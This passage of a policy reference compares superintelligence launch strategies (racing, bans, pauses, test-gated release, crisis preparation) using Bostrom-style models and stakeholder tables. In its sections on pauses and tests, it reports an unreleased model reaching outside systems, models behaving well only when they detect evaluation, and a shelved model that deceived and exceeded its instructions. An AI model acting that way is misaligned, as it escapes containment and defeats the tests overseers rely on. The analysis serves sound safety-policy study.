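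But the 1.4 percent figure depends on the rival's launch risk staying at 50 percent. If the rival is as safe as the first developer, the longer delay is better even at a rate of 5 percent a year. Both assumptions are equally easy to model, and there is no record of launches to show which is more accurate. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several different models. Doing so here would reveal the disagreement but not show which model to believe.

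A model can also expose too many weaknesses. Even without rivals, the 9.5-year delay failed at least one stakeholder in nearly all of the 100 futures tested earlier. An analyst with enough freedom to invent reactions could find a future where any given AI policy fails, including doing nothing. People then have to judge which failures are plausible enough to worry about, which brings back much of the argument about odds that they had hoped to avoid.

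The reply therefore works better as a defence of criticising plans than of approving them. If a plan fails in even one future that everyone finds plausible, that is a good reason to revise it. Success in thousands of futures is much weaker evidence for a plan if none of them includes the reaction that would make it fail. The Colorado analysis had this gap because its futures left out lawsuits.

Analysts could begin with AI policies for which records exist. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as the most reliable signals available. Researchers could use such data to model how chip export controls affect the supply of computing power, then check whether the model reproduces what companies and governments did after earlier controls. This test could show whether their models of strategic reactions work on a decision that people can still reverse, though it would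 not settle when to launch superintelligence.

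## AI policies that could satisfy all three value stances

Governments and AI companies will probably have to choose policies before anyone has a trustworthy model of launch risk. They could race to launch, ban superintelligence indefinitely, pause for a fixed time once the system exists, release it only if it passes safety tests, or prepare for crises while speeding up safety research. At least one of the teacher, the official and the donor can object to each policy in its simplest form. Small changes to the policies remove some of these objections.

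### Racing to launch

In the base future of the illustrative launch example, launch risk starts at 50 percent, and launching at once gives the teacher 96 percent of their own best result, the official 78 percent and the donor 53 percent. If launch risk instead starts at 10 percent, launching at once gives the teacher and the official their best possible results and the donor 93 percent of theirs. So the case for launching at once depends mostly on believing that a launch would already be fairly safe.

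People who favour racing often reply that a rival will launch anyway. As the earlier example showed, this gives the donor a reason to hurry only if the rival is more dangerous. If the rival's risk stayed at 90 percent, the donor would launch at once, but only if the rival had more than about a 12 percent chance of launching each year.

A possible change is to race to build the system but not rush to launch it. Bostrom recommends this approach, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and his argument depends on when safety research makes the most progress.

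### Rapid safety gains once the system exists

Once the system exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress, which slows as researchers use up the easier ideas. He models eight versions of this pattern, and the following table shows one, with launch risk starting at 50 percent.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
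|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 10% | 30% |
| First study of the system | 3.6 months | 70% | 21% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10% | 9% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

For people now alive, the best pause in this version is 1.3 years, counted from the day the system exists. It ends when fast progress does, because after that the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and with 80 percent it is three years. These figures also assume Bostrom's 3 percent discount rate and mild risk aversion.

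The pauses are short partly because of whom he counts. The next table applies the same schedule to the three people, using the simpler formulas from the launch example and a background extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year. It assumes the teacher is still alive when the system arrives and has 15 expected years left.

| Pause | Launch risk | Teacher's life expectancy | Official's life expectancy | Donor's chance that humanity survives |
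|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 987 years | 987 years | 70% |
| 1.3 years | 15% | 1,087 years | 1,147 years | 84% |
| 6.3 years | 9% | 841 years | 1,093 years | 90% |
| 38.9 years | 5% | 114 years | 529 years | 92% |

The donor would pause for 39 years, 30 times as long as the official, but the last 33 of those years add only one or two percentage points for the donor. A pause of about two and a half years gives all three people at least 94 percent of their own best result. In the base future, where progress is steady, no delay can give everyone more than 84 percent. If Bostrom is right about the burst, a fixed pause is a much better compromise than a fixed launch date.

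The donor objects more strongly to shortening the time before the system exists. When Bostrom makes development speed a choice in his model, the best launch date for people now alive is often much earlier. In one version, the system would arrive in 20 years by default, after steady progress of 10 percent a year. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best launch date moves from 20.3 years from now to 4.1. Launch risk rises from about 4 percent to 19 percent, and the donor's chance of survival drops from 94 percent to 80 percent.

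Bostrom's models leave out the impartial view, but he cites earlier research on it. His 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower the risk of extinction. Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that faster economic growth could improve long-run survival by shortening the period in which humanity is able to destroy itself but too poor to spend much on protection. Both could be right, depending on whether delay makes humanity safer.

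### An indefinite ban

All three people rank a permanent ban last in the base future. The donor does so because other dangers eventually wipe out humanity in Binder's model. A donor who thinks humanity could remove those dangers without superintelligence would not have this objection.

The ban looks much better if launch risk is extremely high and cannot be reduced. At a 99 percent risk, a launch gives an expected 14 years of life, less than the 15 that even the teacher has without it. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view of any near-term launch. Their treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced researchers.

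Supporters of the ban would therefore give up little by writing down the conditions for lifting it, and doing so would meet the donor's objection. The teacher and the official would still lose too much time unless medicine improved. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. This would satisfy the official and the student, but not the teacher, who needs a heart treatment soon.

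### How a pause can backfire

So far, the pauses have worked exactly as planned. Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They fall into seven groups:

| Source of harm | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Timing | The pause comes too early, so people think it was pointless and refuse a later one. Or a short pause turns into a permanent ban. |
| Regulation | Paperwork crowds out real safety work, or enforcement creates a control system that drifts towards totalitarianism. |
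| Displacement | Development moves underground, to less cooperative states or, through a national security exemption, to the military. |
| International politics | The pause draws attention to AI's strategic importance, and countries cheat or accuse one another of cheating. |
| Domestic politics | Ignored warnings discredit those who gave them, some campaigners turn violent, or companies close ranks against safety researchers. |
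| The economy | A recession makes people gloomier and more inclined to fight over what they have. |
| Technology | Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Meanwhile, people stay exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. |

A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom notes that the people in charge of a launch may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. By the launch date, similar people may have replaced them and have their own reasons for delay.

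The danger also depends on who pauses. A leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, which requires no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. Bostrom points out that current leads last only a few months. Even a pause that short could be useful, because in the schedule above the first 3.6 months provide almost two-thirds of the safety gain from a 1.3-year pause. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers in the table. A worldwide ban with inspections might keep development from moving to the military, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent.

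### Replies from supporters of a ban or long pause

Supporters can answer some of these points by broadening the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose one that also covers hardware and algorithms, so there should be a smaller leap when it ends. But it would require more surveillance, which increases the danger of an oppressive control system.

Others think coordination would be easier than it looks. In an interview that Reed summarises, the guest argues that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. He also doubts that a pause would stop economic growth, since society could spend years learning to use the models it already has. This second argument is a good answer to the fear of recession, but the first is weaker because even so few leaders can fail to agree. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie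 promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui adds that reaching agreement may be difficult.

The most serious objection to Bostrom's multiphase model is that a system may be dangerous before launch. In his model, the system itself becomes dangerous only at launch, so researchers can study it for years without any risk of its escaping. But in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

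If merely keeping a superintelligent system for study carried a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, the donor's best pause after building it would drop from 39 years to 1.3. The donor would want to do the rest of the waiting before anyone builds it, rather than have it built quickly and pause afterwards. The choice between a short late pause and a long early one therefore depends on whether developers can contain the system and whether the burst of safety progress happens at all, and nobody knows either.

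### Repeated tests in place of a fixed date

A fixed pause ends on the same day whether the research goes well or badly. If launch risk fell by only 2 percent a year after the system arrived, the 1.3-year pause would end with a risk of 29 percent instead of 15 percent. Bostrom's testing model instead lets the launch depend on evidence.

In this model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its starting risk may be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Safety work then reduces the risk on the same kind of schedule as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20 percent of its value, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker updates the chance of each starting level by Bayes' rule. After a pass, that is

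new chance of level *i* = old chance × (1 − *rᵢ*) / *Z*,

where *rᵢ* is the current risk if level *i* is the true one, and *Z* makes the chances add up to one. After a failure, *rᵢ* replaces 1 − *rᵢ*. A computer works backwards from the end to find out, for each date and set of beliefs, whether to launch or wait.

The following table gives estimates for the first five tests in the version where the system exists today and progress later slows to 10 and then 2 percent a year. These estimates are this reference's own calculations from Bostrom's assumptions.

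| Test | Time after the system exists | Estimated launch risk if it has passed every test | Estimated launch risk if it failed only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 24% | 64% |
| 2 | 7 months | 13% | 46% |
| 3 | 18 months | 9% | 34% |
| 4 | 3.6 years | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 5.7 years | 4% | 18% |

The system has a 39 percent chance of passing all five tests. If it does, the official would launch after about a year and a half and the donor after about six years, which narrows their disagreement from decades to a few years. If it fails the first test, the official might launch after six years, while the donor could want to wait for decades. Further tests would help little because they are 11 years apart once progress slows to 2 percent a year.

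Testing raises expected utility for people now alive in all eight versions of Bostrom's model, but it doesn't always make the launch safer. In the version with five years of work before the system exists, tests delay the average launch from 1.5 to 3.0 years after the system exists and cut the average launch risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In the version where the system exists today, tests bring the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In that version, the donor would have been slightly better off without tests, because the decision-maker launches sooner when the results are good.

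In the same version, a system that starts at 99 percent risk launches after 6.1 years on average, when its true risk is still around 31 percent. The tests are too weak to prevent this because, Bostrom says, they usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. A system whose risk stayed at 20 percent would pass five tests in a row about a third of the time.

Real tests could be worse, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and lists the model's awareness of being evaluated among the limitations. If a dangerous system can pass a test as often as a safe one, passing is not evidence that a system is safe.

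The donor can accept releasing AI systems that pass tests if the maximum allowed risk is low enough and outsiders run the tests. The teacher worries that a failed test could delay release indefinitely. Both objections concern details that a regulator can settle beforehand.

### A release policy with signposts and triggers

An adaptive policy needs signposts, which are the indicators people agree to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which they change course. The policy below for releasing a superintelligent model is illustrative, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

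| Signpost | Trigger | Agreed response | Whose objection it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated launch risk | 10 percent or less after at least three tests | Release in stages, with the power to withdraw the model | All three |
| Test result | Any failure | Repair the model, then use new tests that played no part in its training | Donor |
| Quality of the tests | Evidence that the model recognises them | Disregard earlier passes | Donor |
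| Containment | The model reaches an outside computer without permission | Shut it down until independent inspectors approve a restart | All three |
| Safety progress | Estimated risk falls by less than 5 percent in a year | Double research funding and consider another design | Official and teacher |
| Rivals | A competitor is within six months of launching | Propose a joint halt with inspections, but keep the same release standard | Donor |
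| Time | Three years without a release | Publish the results and require a new vote to continue the pause | Teacher |

If the model passed every test in the earlier table, it could be ready after 18 months. That would please the official, and the donor would face an estimated risk of 9 percent instead of the 19 percent at the official's original launch date. A donor who insists on 5 percent would still object, and the policy can only make that argument happen earlier, at a calmer time.

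The row about rivals would be the hardest to follow. A government that expects a reckless competitor to launch within months will be tempted to lower its own standard, and as the earlier calculation showed, the donor might agree with doing so. Bostrom also doubts that regulators could define the safety criteria precisely enough. OpenAI's proposal that developers prove their safeguards at each new level of capability has the same problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

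### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

AI companies already make some release decisions this way. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model also failed to follow instructions in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report (cited in Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

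The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned release because of test results, even in a competitive market. But outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or when OpenAI set it. If OpenAI set it only after seeing the results, the decision was good judgement rather than an adaptive policy.

OpenAI's treatment of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, was closer to one. The company's safety framework already had a "critical" level for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it expanded testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. It then concluded that the model did meet the critical level and released it on September 3 with stronger protections, according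 to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The trigger led to more precautions but didn't stop the release. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, so it was a weak commitment.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, by which time a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also on sale, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if waiting meant losing the lead for good. It also can't show how many dangerous models would pass the same tests, since the public learns mainly about the failures that tests catch.

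The case also doesn't show that a test-based policy can satisfy people with different values, because a seven-week delay hardly matters to the teacher and no one claimed that GPT-6.1 Astra could cure ageing or kill everyone. It does support checking models before they reach the public. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that would require developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would help with the danger that a system does harm while its developers are still studying it.

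### Crisis preparation and faster safety research

Preparation probably has the fewest opponents, because it is useful whatever the launch date. If emergency plans and shutdown powers prevented a fifth of the launches that would otherwise kill everyone, then with the 9.5-year delay in the base future, the teacher's life expectancy would rise from 607 years to 635, the official's from 899 to 942, and humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 84 percent.

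The donor's gain disappears if the official responds by launching earlier. With the lower risk, the official's best delay drops from 9.5 years to 7.2, when launch risk is 19 percent, the same as before. Humanity's chance of survival is again 80 percent, because the official has used all the extra safety to save time. This is a milder form of Binder's warning about sharing safety techniques. The donor should therefore support preparation only if it comes with a maximum launch risk or a fixed date.

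Faster safety research has the same weakness, although it also does the most to make a compromise possible. The official might object to its cost if the money came from hospitals. The teacher might object to shutdown powers that officials could use too readily, since losing access to the system might also mean losing a treatment. Limiting how long emergency shutdowns can last and having them independently reviewed would address much of that concern. The measures that topped most of Mengesha and colleagues' rankings, such as choosing who is in charge, need few resources and give the teacher little reason to object.

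Preparation and research cannot replace a decision about when to launch, but they fit well with a policy of launching only after the system passes tests. This combination has the best chance of satisfying all three people, provided the tests work and the developer can contain the system.

### Where the verdicts come from

The model results in this table depend on the illustrative figures used above.

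| Policy | Supported by a model | Supported by argument only | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to launch | The donor objects at a 50 percent starting risk. At 10 percent, everyone gets at least 93 percent of their own best. | Racing could lead rivals to take more risks. | How high launch risk is today |
| Indefinite ban | The teacher and the official object unless launch risk is extremely high and stays there. Binder's donor objects too. | Conditions for lifting the ban would meet the donor's objection. | Whether states would comply, and whether they would ever lift it |
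| Fixed pause once the system exists | With a burst of safety progress, a pause of about 2.5 years gives everyone at least 94 percent of their own best. | A pause could backfire in many ways, and supporters can answer some of them. | Whether the burst will happen, and whether developers can contain the system |
| Release conditional on tests | Tests help people now alive on average, but can raise launch risk. | A strict standard and a time limit could meet the donor's and the teacher's objections. | Whether tests work on a system that recognises them |
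| Crisis preparation and faster research | Everyone gains if the launch date stays fixed. The donor gains nothing if the official launches earlier in response. | Limits on shutdown powers would reassure the teacher. | How many disasters preparation would prevent, and how much money speeds up research |
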